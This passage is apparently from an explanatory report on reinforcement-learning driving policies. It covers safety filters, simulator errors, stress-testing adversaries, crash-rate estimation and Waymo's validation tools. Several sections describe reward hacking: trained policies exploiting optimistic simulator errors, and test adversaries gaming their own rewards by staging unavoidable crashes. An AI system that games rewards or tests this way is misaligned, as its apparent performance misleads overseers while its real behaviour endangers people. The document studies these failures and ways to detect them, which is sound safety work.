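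If the filter always stays on, a policy's dependence on it may not affect performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained without regard to the filter can eventually perform as well with the filter on as one trained to account for the safety constraints. The navigation results fit this, since the two filtered policies scored 98.8% and 99.0%. Dependence becomes dangerous when the filter fails, because the policy then proposes unsafe actions that it never had to learn to avoid. Penalising the filter's corrections gives the car a second layer of protection, though not against hitting a pedestrian whom the sensors miss, since neither the policy nor the filter would have information about that pedestrian.

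### Waymo's validation layer

In August 2026, Waymo said that a separate, AI-based safety system in its robotaxis checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The system acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo presents this filter as its answer to the "black box" problem, which is that it is hard to tell how a single network that turns camera images into steering commands makes its decisions.

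The company says the layer uses techniques from RL and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so the layer is itself partly learned. A proof like the one for RSS covers fixed rules and would not automatically extend to the learned parts.

In its post, Waymo gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes, how many of its interventions are unnecessary or how many dangerous paths it misses. Waymo also doesn't say there what the car does after the layer rejects a path, whether the driving software is trained with the layer running, or how well the software would drive without it. The post describes the layer as independent but doesn't specify whether it detects road users itself or relies on the driving software's detections, in which case both could miss the same pedestrian.

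## What driving simulators get wrong, and how policies learn from the errors

A safety filter predicts a few seconds of traffic, and a wrong prediction can let a dangerous action through. A policy in training depends on the simulator's predictions for the whole drive, because the simulator determines what follows from each action. If a manoeuvre is safer in the simulator than on the road, RL teaches the policy to use it more often.

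### Four kinds of simulator

An *object-level simulator* takes a map and every vehicle's action, and returns positions, speeds and lane lines as numbers. It is fast because it draws no images. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists speeds on one server-grade graphics processor of 319,000 vehicle steps a second for Waymax, which runs recorded Waymo scenes, and 745,000 for PufferDrive, which the Tartu team adapted. Gigaflow's developers report 4.4 billion steps an hour on eight processors, or about 1.2 million a second, but *TerraZero* lists it at 530,000.

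A *game-engine simulator* such as CARLA takes control commands for cars in a hand-built town and returns camera images and other sensor readings. According to Wu and colleagues, drawing the images limits these simulators to tens of frames a second. At 50 frames a second, one simulated car would need more than 600 years to collect the trillion steps that Gigaflow used.

A *reconstruction*, such as HUGSIM, starts from camera recordings of a real drive. Software turns them into a three-dimensional model of the scene, then draws what the cameras would have recorded from a slightly different position. The images look real, but the recordings cover only the surfaces that were in the cameras' view.

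A *world model* takes recent camera images and the ego vehicle's planned path, often with the positions of other road users, and generates video of what would follow. Such models compress several video frames into one. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker, reports a speed of 1.15 compressed frames a second for seven cameras on one processor.

| Kind of simulator | Speed | Realism | How far the car may leave the recording |
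|---|---|---|---|
| Object-level | Hundreds of thousands of steps a second | No images; simplified physics | Anywhere on the map |
| Game-engine | Tens of frames a second | Artificial images; more detailed physics | Anywhere in the town |
| Reconstruction | Far slower than object-level | Near-photographic close to the recorded path | A short distance (NAVSIM's second version stays within two metres to either side) |
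| World model | About one compressed frame a second per processor | Near-photographic, but the network invents part of the scene | No fixed limit, but with more and more invention |

Some simulators fall between these kinds. The Gigapixel simulator in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) draws the camera view of a world made of plain boxes and strips, at 50,000 steps a second on one processor.

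### Gigaflow's three million kilometres

Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, with up to 150 vehicles in each, on altered copies of eight maps with 136 km of road. The policy gathered about 9,500 years of driving experience over 1.6 billion km. In a long test among copies of itself, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues equate that distance to 17.5 years of continuous driving, which implies an average speed of about 20 km/h.

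The policy's result is almost four times better than the American rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, but the two figures aren't comparable. Every other driver in the test was a copy of the policy, so it had encountered their habits throughout training. The cars also obeyed the same simplified physics as in training, and the policy received nearby vehicles' positions as numbers instead of finding them in camera images.

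Other simulators remove some of these advantages. Without extra training, the policy beat the best specialised policies on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although it had never seen human driving. It also crashed far more often than in self-play. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports that it scored 93 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes but hit another vehicle 0.07 times per kilometre, or about once every 14 km.

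In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who developed the policy, examined every collision and attribute most to problems with the benchmark, such as simulated cars swerving into the ego vehicle or scenarios starting with two road users already overlapping. They count only five collisions as avoidable and the policy's fault. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so together they cover less than 4,410 km. Even by the developers' count, the policy caused at least one collision per 882 km. These scenes may be harder than ordinary driving, and some contain recording errors, so this rate doesn't measure safety on real roads.

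### Why training finds the errors

Suppose a policy can wait for a long gap in traffic or force its way into a short one. Forcing its way in earns 1 point for the time saved, and a crash loses 500. On the road, one driver in 100 fails to brake for a car that forces its way in, but in the simulator every driver brakes.

| | Average return in the simulator | Average return on the road |
|---|---|---|
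| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Force | 1 | 1 − 0.01 × 500 = −4 |

RL training favours forcing manoeuvres. The simulator predicts 99 of 100 of them correctly, and human drivers rarely attempt them, so the error would barely show up in a test on recorded driving. But once forcing increases reward, the trained policy does it at every opportunity and encounters the error far more often than the recorded drivers did.

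The opposite error does less damage. If simulated drivers braked less reliably than real ones, the policy would wait too often and lose some time. Training therefore steers the policy towards the simulator's optimistic errors and away from its pessimistic ones. Rahmani and colleagues note that the resulting actions can look optimal inside a learned model but fail in the real environment.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers trained simulators of a four-legged robot on 10,000 rows of recorded walking that contained no falls, then trained walking policies inside them. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in these learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. In the learned simulators, they had reached situations 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recordings as those reached by the original developers' policy.

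Cornelisse and colleagues point out that simulated road users in two leading imitation-trained traffic models collide in 5–6% of scenarios and leave the road in 6–12%, though the people in the recordings rarely or never did either. A policy trained in such traffic may receive penalties for crashes it didn't cause. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that existing traffic models are biased towards scenes in which the model controls every vehicle. During policy training, however, the policy controls one of the vehicles, so a simulator that scores highly for realistic traffic may still be unsuitable for training.

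### When a simulator is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem a formal definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ in reality and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its average return in the simulator, with the same reward in both. The simulator is *exploitable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

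Waiting and forcing are such a pair. The main theorem is that every simulator that ranks policies differently from reality is exploitable if the set of policies contains at least one policy together with all small adjustments to it. The proof compares the directions of small policy changes that raise the simulated return with those that raise the real return. If these directions differ anywhere, some small change raises the simulated return and lowers the real one.

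The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and it excludes cases where all policies score the same. Real traffic is continuous and only partly visible, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it. The theorem still holds if the choice is restricted to nearly optimal policies.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Two rankings can differ without any reversal only if one has a tie where the other doesn't, and the theorem rules out simulators whose only mistakes involve such ties. It doesn't show that a reversal is large or that training will find it.

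A further result limits the size of reversals. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the simulator's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, over all situations and actions. No pair of policies is then reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ points in both rankings if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. To rule out reversals of more than 1 point, $\delta$ must be below 0.0001. If the simulator shows a safe pass in even one situation where a collision is certain, $\delta$ is 1. The exact form of the bound then rules out only reversals of more than 99 points, so it offers no practical protection.

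### World models that rarely imagine a crash

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that driving datasets contain almost only interactions that ended safely, because crashes are rare and the people collecting the data usually prevent them. A learned world model trained on these recordings therefore learns what follows a dangerous moment almost entirely from cases where everyone escaped.

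The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings in which the filming car crashed. They gave each world model one camera image from about 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds before impact, along with the car's actual path from that moment. The model had to predict how the other road users would move. People then watched the generated videos and recorded whether a collision occurred.

Two existing models, Vista and GEM, mostly generated safe endings even when the video started half a second before impact. Often the simulated car did not follow its given trajectory, for instance because it slowed down, or the other vehicle kept pace and the gap never closed. In some videos the other road user vanished.

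The researchers' proposed fix is a *neutral world model* trained on 6,194 crash clips alongside routine driving. They also gave errors around other road users more weight in training, because a pedestrian may fill only a small part of the image.

| Test | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined the crash, 0.5 s before impact (100 clips) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Imagined a crash in safe dashcam clips (50 clips) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
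| Van test: correct choice before the dummy crossed (30 moments) | 100% | – | 90% |
| Van test: correct choice once the dummy was crossing (30 moments) | 30% | – | 100% |

The comparison somewhat favours the new model because it had trained on other videos from the same dashcam collection. Its low rate of false alarms on safe clips from that collection shows that it didn't simply associate dashcam footage with crashes. Comparing it with a version trained only on the safe dashcam clips would separate the effect of seeing crashes from that of familiar footage.

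In each of the van test's six trials, a person drove a research van at low speed in Wisconsin while a pedestrian dummy on a cart crossed its path. No world model controlled the van. Afterwards, each model predicted what would happen if the van continued or braked, and a scoring formula selected one of the two actions. The driver's actual action counted as correct. All three of the neutral model's errors were decisions to brake slightly early, whereas Vista's errors were decisions to continue towards the dummy.

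The researchers also used the models to choose between two planners' paths in 200 difficult NAVSIM scenes where only one path succeeded. The chosen paths averaged a PDMS of 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral model. Perfect choices would have scored 0.959.

These experiments test the choice between ready-made paths, not RL. If an RL reward were computed from the imagined video, the same bias would weaken the crash penalty. With a model that shows only 12% of the collisions an action would cause, a penalty of 10 would shrink to an average of 1.2 for each collision the action would cause.

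### Randomising the simulator

In *domain randomisation*, developers vary the simulator's settings $\xi$ from drive to drive, and train for the best average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

When developers vary the simulator's settings, a trick that works under only one setting earns little. In the merging example, they could vary the share of drivers who fail to brake between 0 and 2%. Forcing a merge would then return −4 on average, and the policy would learn to wait. With a range of only 0 to 0.2%, forcing a merge would return 0.5 on average, and the policy would still do it. The range has to reflect how real drivers behave, which the developers are unsure about.

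The most direct evidence for driving comes from the Tartu policies, whose move to CARLA depended on varying steering and acceleration in training. Gigaflow added noise to the car's own state and movement, and its policy coped with nuPlan and Waymax recordings in which objects appeared late and traffic-light states were missing. Wu and colleagues varied vehicle dynamics, sizes and reward weights, and added construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. Their policy had the best results on nuPlan's standard test and on InterPlan, a set of unusual situations. Both systems combine many techniques, so their scores don't isolate the effect of randomisation.

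Randomisation can't correct an error in a parameter that nobody thought to vary, or one whose real value lies outside the chosen range. The Tartu team's friction range, for instance, is 0.7 to 1.3, which leaves out icy roads, where the coefficient is closer to 0.1.

### Adding bad driving to the data

Developers can also improve the world model by training it on simulated driving that would be too dangerous to record on real roads. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) combined about 4 million clips of real driving with 88,000 from the CARLA simulator, in some of which the car's steering and speed were random. It then used 540 Waymo scenes to measure how far the car's movement in generated video differed from the path the model was given. The error was 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them. Real video scored 0.58, so much of the remaining error comes from the measurement method.

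Making about 2% of the clips simulated helped the model follow instructions better. But this measurement used paths that human drivers had taken. For dangerous paths, people compared videos from different models, and most chose ReSim's as more realistic and better at following the path. The dashcam experiment counted the real collisions a model missed, but neither of these tests does. Training on clips from CARLA may also pass on the simulator's errors about how cars skid and collide.

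To find the data that matter most, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*) train an opposing policy by RL, with the simulator's error as its reward, and collect real data in the situations that policy reaches. On continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the important situations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. In driving, those situations could include near-crashes, which nobody can safely stage in traffic.

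### Staying near the recordings

Another approach discourages the policy from entering situations where the world model's predictions are uncertain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a method called MOReL, which treats uncertain transitions as dead ends, so a policy gains nothing by entering them. The human-like anchors and the offline method ICDP described earlier similarly limit how far a policy may depart from recorded behaviour.

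The robot experiment supports this reasoning, since the policies that always fell had strayed furthest from the data. But staying close to the recordings doesn't make up for failures missing from them. A policy trained in the original developers' released simulator stayed much closer, at 1.9 times the reference distance, yet that simulator predicted none of the policy's eight falls, even 0.2 seconds ahead. When the researchers rebuilt the simulator with five prediction heads, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

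In driving, a strict limit would also keep the car out of the unusual situations that RL is meant to prepare it for.

### Checking in a second simulator

A policy that exploits an error in one simulator will probably do worse in a simulator without that error. Testing in CARLA exposed the Tartu policy's trick at red lights, and changing the simulated controller alone reversed the gains of three NAVSIM models.

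Rowe and colleagues trained a policy in Gigapixel's world of boxes, adapted its vision to real images and tested it in HUGSIM. The policy averaged 38.5 out of 100, against 35.7 for the same kind of planner trained on human driving, but it did worse in the hardest group of scenes, scoring 21.6 against 32.5.

Testing a policy in a second simulator can miss errors that both simulators share. In the CARLA tests of the Gigaflow and Tartu policies, the simulator supplied the positions of other road users directly, so those tests couldn't show how the policies would drive with faulty sensors. The test also becomes weaker if developers keep adjusting a policy until it passes, because the second simulator is then part of training.

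### What XPeng and Xiaomi report

*X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a world model that the Chinese carmaker XPeng uses to test and train driving policies. The model generates matching video for seven cameras from the car's motion, other road users' positions, road geometry and traffic lights. The policy receives the video and chooses an action, the simulator moves the car, and the model generates the next frames. XPeng says that it has run RL training with this system from start to finish, and that its road testers noticed improvements. It does not report quantitative road results or training details.

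The published results compare X-World 1.6 with version 1.0. When a policy drove in video generated by the new version, the end points of its planned paths were, on average, 20.9% closer to those it planned from real video than with version 1.0. Reviewers judged that the new version reproduced known driving failures better in 19% of cases, about equally well in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%. These figures show progress, but they don't measure how often either version reproduces a failure correctly. X-World's developers also warn that the model may not faithfully restore parts of a scene that have been hidden for a long time.

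Xiaomi gives more detail. Its researchers trained an existing driving policy by RL inside their world model, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, leaving the road and short times to collision. They then tested it on 1,000 NAVSIM scenes:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Scenes completed successfully | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.61 s | 0.74 s |
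| Progress | 84.7% | 84.5% |

The RL-trained policy collided in eight fewer scenes, so some of the drop may be chance. More importantly, the test used new scenes but the same simulator as training, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator would also improve on this test. The report gives no result for the RL-trained policy in a second simulator or on a road.

Xiaomi's reward partly avoids the problem of vanishing cars because it detects collisions from the recorded shapes and positions of objects, not from the generated video. The report doesn't make clear whether the surrounding traffic reacts to the policy's car. In one of its examples, the policy without RL waits behind a stopped vehicle until another car hits it from behind, which is typical of non-reactive traffic. If the traffic was non-reactive, some of the improvement from RL may come from learning to avoid cars that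 never brake for it.

To cover rare events, Xiaomi also trained the world model on crashes simulated in CARLA and other graphics software, and on dangerous scenes made by a video generator. The report shows a plausible rear-end collision but doesn't measure how often the model misses real collisions.

The report does compare the simulator with real vehicles in another experiment. Six versions of Xiaomi's policy ranked in the same order in the simulator as in vehicle tests for dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of magnitude 0.88 and 0.84. With only six policies, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. The agreement is encouraging for using the simulator to compare finished policies. It is weaker evidence that the simulator is reliable for training, because RL can lead a policy to exploit errors that those six versions never encountered.

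## How failures are searched for before a car reaches the road

A competent policy rarely crashes in ordinary simulated traffic, so random test drives reveal few of its failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in a highway scenario where a car cuts in ahead of it. They added random errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position and ran the scenario 2,000 times, which took 26 hours. The truck never hit the car, while the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40% of its runs.

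A truck that crashed in 0.15% of cut-ins, or about one in 670, would still have a 5% chance of getting through two thousand of them without a crash. Because clean runs can miss failures this rare, developers search for them deliberately. These searches test the trained driver, whereas Gu's model checker examines the reward before training. Several of the searches use RL to find failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

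*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) trains an adversary by RL to make the car fail. The adversary controls the random parts of the simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements or the errors in the car's sensors. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted the method from tests of aircraft collision avoidance. In Warner and colleagues' version, the adversary's reward is

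$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision} \\ -\alpha - c\,d_{\min} & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(a) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(a)$ is how likely the disturbance $a$ would be in normal operation, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the vehicles, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are weights. If the disturbances are independent, their log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. Among sequences that end in a crash, the most likely one therefore has the highest return. The distance term guides the adversary before it has caused its first crash.

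Koren and colleagues tried this on a simple driving model that approached a crosswalk at 25 mph. When a pedestrian started a little way back from the road, the adversary hardly had to change anything to cause a crash, because the car ignored people until they stepped into the road, when it was too late to stop. A developer can use this result to make the car respond to people who are still approaching the kerb.

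Against the commercial truck, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. The adversary chose the sensor errors, so this is not the truck's crash rate. Causing a crash raises the adversary's return whenever it lowers the log-probability of the errors by less than $\alpha + c\,d_{\min}$, so a larger $\alpha$ allows less likely errors. Warner and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5,000, which meant the adversary could gain by using extremely unlikely errors. In their tuning runs, reducing $\alpha$ from 10,000 to 1,000 cut the share of runs with a crash from 96% to 72%, but the errors that caused the crashes were more plausible.

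They also tried DiFS, which trains a network to generate sequences of sensor errors. The method repeatedly keeps the 30% of sequences that bring the vehicles closest together and retrains the network on them. DiFS caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but its errors were more plausible than AST's and its failures were more varied. Warner and colleagues classed five of the nine as planner failures and four as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s².

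That classification may be too lenient on the planner. The braking a truck needs depends on its closing speed and the remaining gap, so it rises steeply just before an impact, even if the planner could have prevented the crash by braking earlier. On average, the required braking passed the 7 m/s² limit only 0.23 seconds before contact.

### When the tester stages unavoidable crashes

An AST adversary can hack its own proxy reward. In two of Koren and colleagues' three scenarios, the adversary steered a pedestrian into the car. The reward counted any collision as a success, even though these collisions gave the developer no reason to change the car.

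In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found the same problem at a crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians. They counted any approach closer than half a metre as a failure. In all 25 failures that ordinary AST returned, a pedestrian had moved too close to a car.

Corso and colleagues tested two fixes to the adversary's reward. The first used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to decide fault, counting a collision only if the car had responded improperly for a set share of the run. The second gave the adversary more reward for failures that differed from those it had already found. With the second reward, the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures. In four others, the car came too close to a pedestrian, and in the remaining six, the second car followed the first too closely.

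### Estimating crash rates with weights

A collection of staged crashes doesn't tell a developer how often the car would crash on the road. *Importance sampling* can estimate this from a simulation that makes crashes artificially common. It gives each run a weight $W_i$, the probability of the run's events in natural traffic divided by their probability in the test:

$$\hat P(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ crashes}]\,W_i, \qquad W_i = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

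In situation $s_k$, other vehicles make manoeuvre $u_k$ with probability $P$ in natural traffic and $q$ in the test, so the run's weight is multiplied by $P/q$. Suppose a driver would cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and the test raises this to half the time. A run with the cut-in has its weight multiplied by 0.0002, and a run without it by about 2.

This can greatly reduce the number of trips needed. Suppose a car crashes on one trip in a million. The standard error of the estimated crash rate, as a fraction of that rate, is about one divided by the square root of the number of crashes observed. Reducing it to 10% therefore requires 100 crashes, or about 100 million random trips. If the test makes crashes 10,000 times as frequent, 10,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. Each crash is given a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is still one in a million.

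This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the model of natural traffic is right, that every crash possible in natural traffic is also possible in the test, and that the crashes have roughly equal weights. Suppose the test makes nine-tenths of the car's crashes more common but leaves the other tenth at their natural frequency. In 999 out of 1,000 such tests, no crash from that tenth would occur, and the estimate would be about 10% too low. In the remaining test, one such crash, with a weight of 1, would make the estimate about 100 times too high. The estimates would still be right on average.

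### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) used RL to train an adversary that controls the background traffic in such a test. Most moments on a highway are harmless, so the adversary learns nothing about crashes from them. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data, 99.3% of the steps in one experiment, and joined up the dangerous ones. The adversary then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

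To estimate crash rates, their network sets the probability that the most critical nearby vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre. All other vehicles drive naturally. The reward for a run is

$$r = -\mathbf{1}[\text{crash}]\; W_{\pi}\, W_{b}$$

where $W_\pi$ is the run's weight under the policy in training and $W_b$ its weight under the policy that collected the data. The network gets no bonus for a crash. It loses least when crashes have small weights, and this makes the estimate less variable.

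Feng and colleagues kept the data-collecting policy fixed. When they instead collected data with the policy being trained, the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate, even though the policy had seemed to improve by causing more and more crashes.

On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs with random testing and 91,000 with trained traffic. The trained traffic reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 2,100, although it made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent as in natural traffic. With equal weights, about 9,400 runs would have been enough, so unequal weights probably account for most of the tenfold difference between 9,400 and 91,000.

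The team also tested a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while random testing needs more than 20 million tests.

Liu, Yan and colleagues later ran a newer version of Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of Michigan drivers. Autoware also failed eight of 14 fixed scenarios, including one where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its performance may not match that of commercial systems.

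Such an estimate depends on how often simulated people make mistakes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) scales the probability of each human error until the simulated crash types match real statistics. The method assumes that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to the error's probability. This holds only for small changes, so the method adjusts the probabilities in repeated steps. The statistics describe crashes in existing traffic, and an RL policy that brakes or merges in unfamiliar ways might provoke human errors that are rare in those records.

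### Adversarial traffic and retraining

Other adversaries drive a car themselves. In *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026), an RL adversary shares a simulated two-lane highway with a driver also trained by RL. The adversary gets 30 points for a collision only if it kept a safe distance when it cut in or braked. A second algorithm then replays the adversary's successful manoeuvres from different starting positions, lanes and speeds.

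With the same testing budget, Humeniuk and colleagues' full method found 60–70% more valid failures than the RL adversary alone. They grouped roughly 200 distinct failures for each of two drivers into about 12 patterns. An older adversary rewarded for any collision found fewer valid failures than a search over fixed sequences of manoeuvres. Both drivers had trained for only 8,000 steps, so the results don't show how many failures the method would find in a mature system.

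Whether a failure is valid also depends on the assumed reaction time and braking. *Dynasto* assumes that the driver reacts in 0.2 seconds and that both cars can brake at 5 m/s². If both are travelling at 25 m/s, the adversary may cut in as little as 10 metres ahead. With the RSS settings from the earlier 40-metre example, the gap would have to be at least 58 metres. A crash after a cut-in at 30 metres would therefore be the tested driver's fault under *Dynasto*'s assumptions but the adversary's under those RSS settings.

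Developers can retrain a policy against the adversary that defeated it. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a highway driving policy among rule-based cars, trained adversaries to make it crash, and then trained a new policy among those adversaries. An adversary earned 1 point if only the policy's car crashed, 0.5 if both crashed and −1 if only the adversary did. It could earn points even when the policy's car had no way to avoid the crash.

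In 100 test runs among adversaries, the retrained driver lasted longer and earned more reward than the original, but neither measure is a crash rate. The ego vehicle lost 1 point for a collision and could earn 0.8 points per step by driving fast in the right-hand lane. As with the 2017 CARLA reward, a crash therefore reduced the total reward mainly by ending the run.

The test also used the same kind of adversary as the training, so it doesn't show whether the driver became more robust in general. The driver might have learned to avoid the manoeuvre one adversary used most, much as Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policy adapted to its own copies. A stronger test would use separately trained adversaries with different rewards, and would also include ordinary traffic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that a driving system that passes a critical test may still fail an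 easier one. Realistic hazards would also help. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) guides simulated road users with records of real crashes that resemble the current scene.

### The Waymo Critic

Adversarial testing needs a definition of failure, and a collision is the easiest one to write. The Waymo Critic uses a broader definition. Waymo describes it as an AI system that looks for undesirable driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. It checks safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness of turns and comfort of braking. Engineers can then concentrate on the most complex cases.

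Waymo says that without a discerning Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". RL increases this risk. Suppose a training reward fails to penalize one of ten kinds of bad driving. Training reduces the other nine, so most of the bad driving that remains is the unpenalized kind. If developers test the policy with the same reward, they will find almost nothing wrong. An evaluator that misses different kinds of bad driving could catch much of what remains.

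Like a second simulator, a separate judge helps less if it misses the same failures as the reward or if developers train on its judgments. Developers could keep a second judge, or a set of human reviews, out of training. Waymo's description of the Critic gives no figures for how often it misses bad driving or flags good driving as bad.

### ReD, a virtual human driver

Reference drivers help determine which crashes a car should have avoided. ReD (Reference Driver), which Waymo (2026) announced in June, simulates how a careful and competent person would respond to a conflict. Waymo's older model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver watching the conflict and mainly models when that driver would react. ReD also models whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both.

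Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the research model behind ReD. It works in repeated steps:

1. It estimates another vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow.
2. It predicts several possible paths for that vehicle, favouring paths that follow traffic norms until the vehicle starts to break them.
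3. It adds up "surprise", a measure of how badly its current plan fits what it expects to happen.
4. When the total passes a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and selects the best one it finds.

In one example, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The model allows 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

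The model also reproduces human failures. In a driving-simulator study, an oncoming car veered into the participant's lane. When the car headed straight for them, most participants crashed, and so did the model in 82% of its runs. Evaluating ten times as many plans reduced the model's crash rate to 52%. Schumann and colleagues had tuned the model's settings by hand to fit this scenario and one with a braking car ahead, so the match partly results from this tuning. They then tested the same settings at a junction they had not used for tuning.

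A tester could replay a crash that an adversary caused, with ReD in place of the ego vehicle. If ReD avoids the crash, the tested car probably should have too. If ReD also crashes, the result is harder to interpret, because a car with faster reactions might have escaped. A car could perform as well as ReD and still crash in most of those head-on encounters.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with NIEON in this way, using reconstructed fatal crashes. In 16 simulated conflicts, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%, so less than half as much risk remained with Waymo's software. The study measured responses to dangerous behaviour by others, so it doesn't show how often the software itself would create danger.

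### Searching for harm without a collision

In the earlier lane-change example, the ego vehicle forces the driver behind to brake at 4 m/s², but nobody crashes. The AST reward penalizes the adversary for that run because it ended without a collision, so the search moves away from the run unless it leads towards a crash.

| Method | Reward hacking it can find | Negative side effects it can find |
|---|---|---|
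| AST and adversarial traffic | Exploits that can end in a crash, such as passing a red light in the oncoming lane | Those that meet the test's definition of failure |
| Importance-weighted testing | How often such exploits lead to crashes | Crashes between other vehicles, if the test counts them |
| Waymo Critic | Illegal or uncomfortable driving, even without a crash | Those the Critic can recognise |
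| ReD | Exploits that make the car respond worse than a careful person | Conflicts that a careful person would have avoided entering |

None of these methods directly measures unsafe exploration, because they test policies that have stopped learning. Developers could run the same searches on a partly trained policy before training it further on a real vehicle. But that training would change the policy, so a good result might soon be out of date.

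People watching the tests can notice harm that the crash count misses. Liu and colleagues saw Autoware stop during a left turn on a green light and block the traffic behind it, because it had predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. In a roundabout, another vehicle encroached slightly and triggered a planning error that left Autoware stuck.

AST can search for this kind of harm if developers change its definition of failure, since Koren and colleagues' method accepts any event a simulator can detect. A developer could count a run as a failure if the ego vehicle makes someone brake at 4 m/s² or blocks a junction for more than ten seconds. The adversary would then search for traffic in which the policy does either. It would still miss the pedestrian soaked by a puddle unless the definition included that too.

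## What evidence from real vehicles shows

Searches for failures in simulation can miss those that depend on something the simulator gets wrong. Testing on real roads avoids that problem, but serious crashes are so rare that a short record without one is only weak evidence that a vehicle is safe.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

Suppose a car is involved in fatal crashes at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and the crashes are independent of each other. It then drives $n$ miles without one with probability $e^{-\lambda n}$. That probability falls to 5% when

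$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ miles without a fatal crash, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied nearly the same formula to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to do this. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

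These are minimum figures, because they assume a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, a tester has to observe about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 220 million miles through March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 271.3 million through June, according to Waymo. At the pace between those two totals, 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

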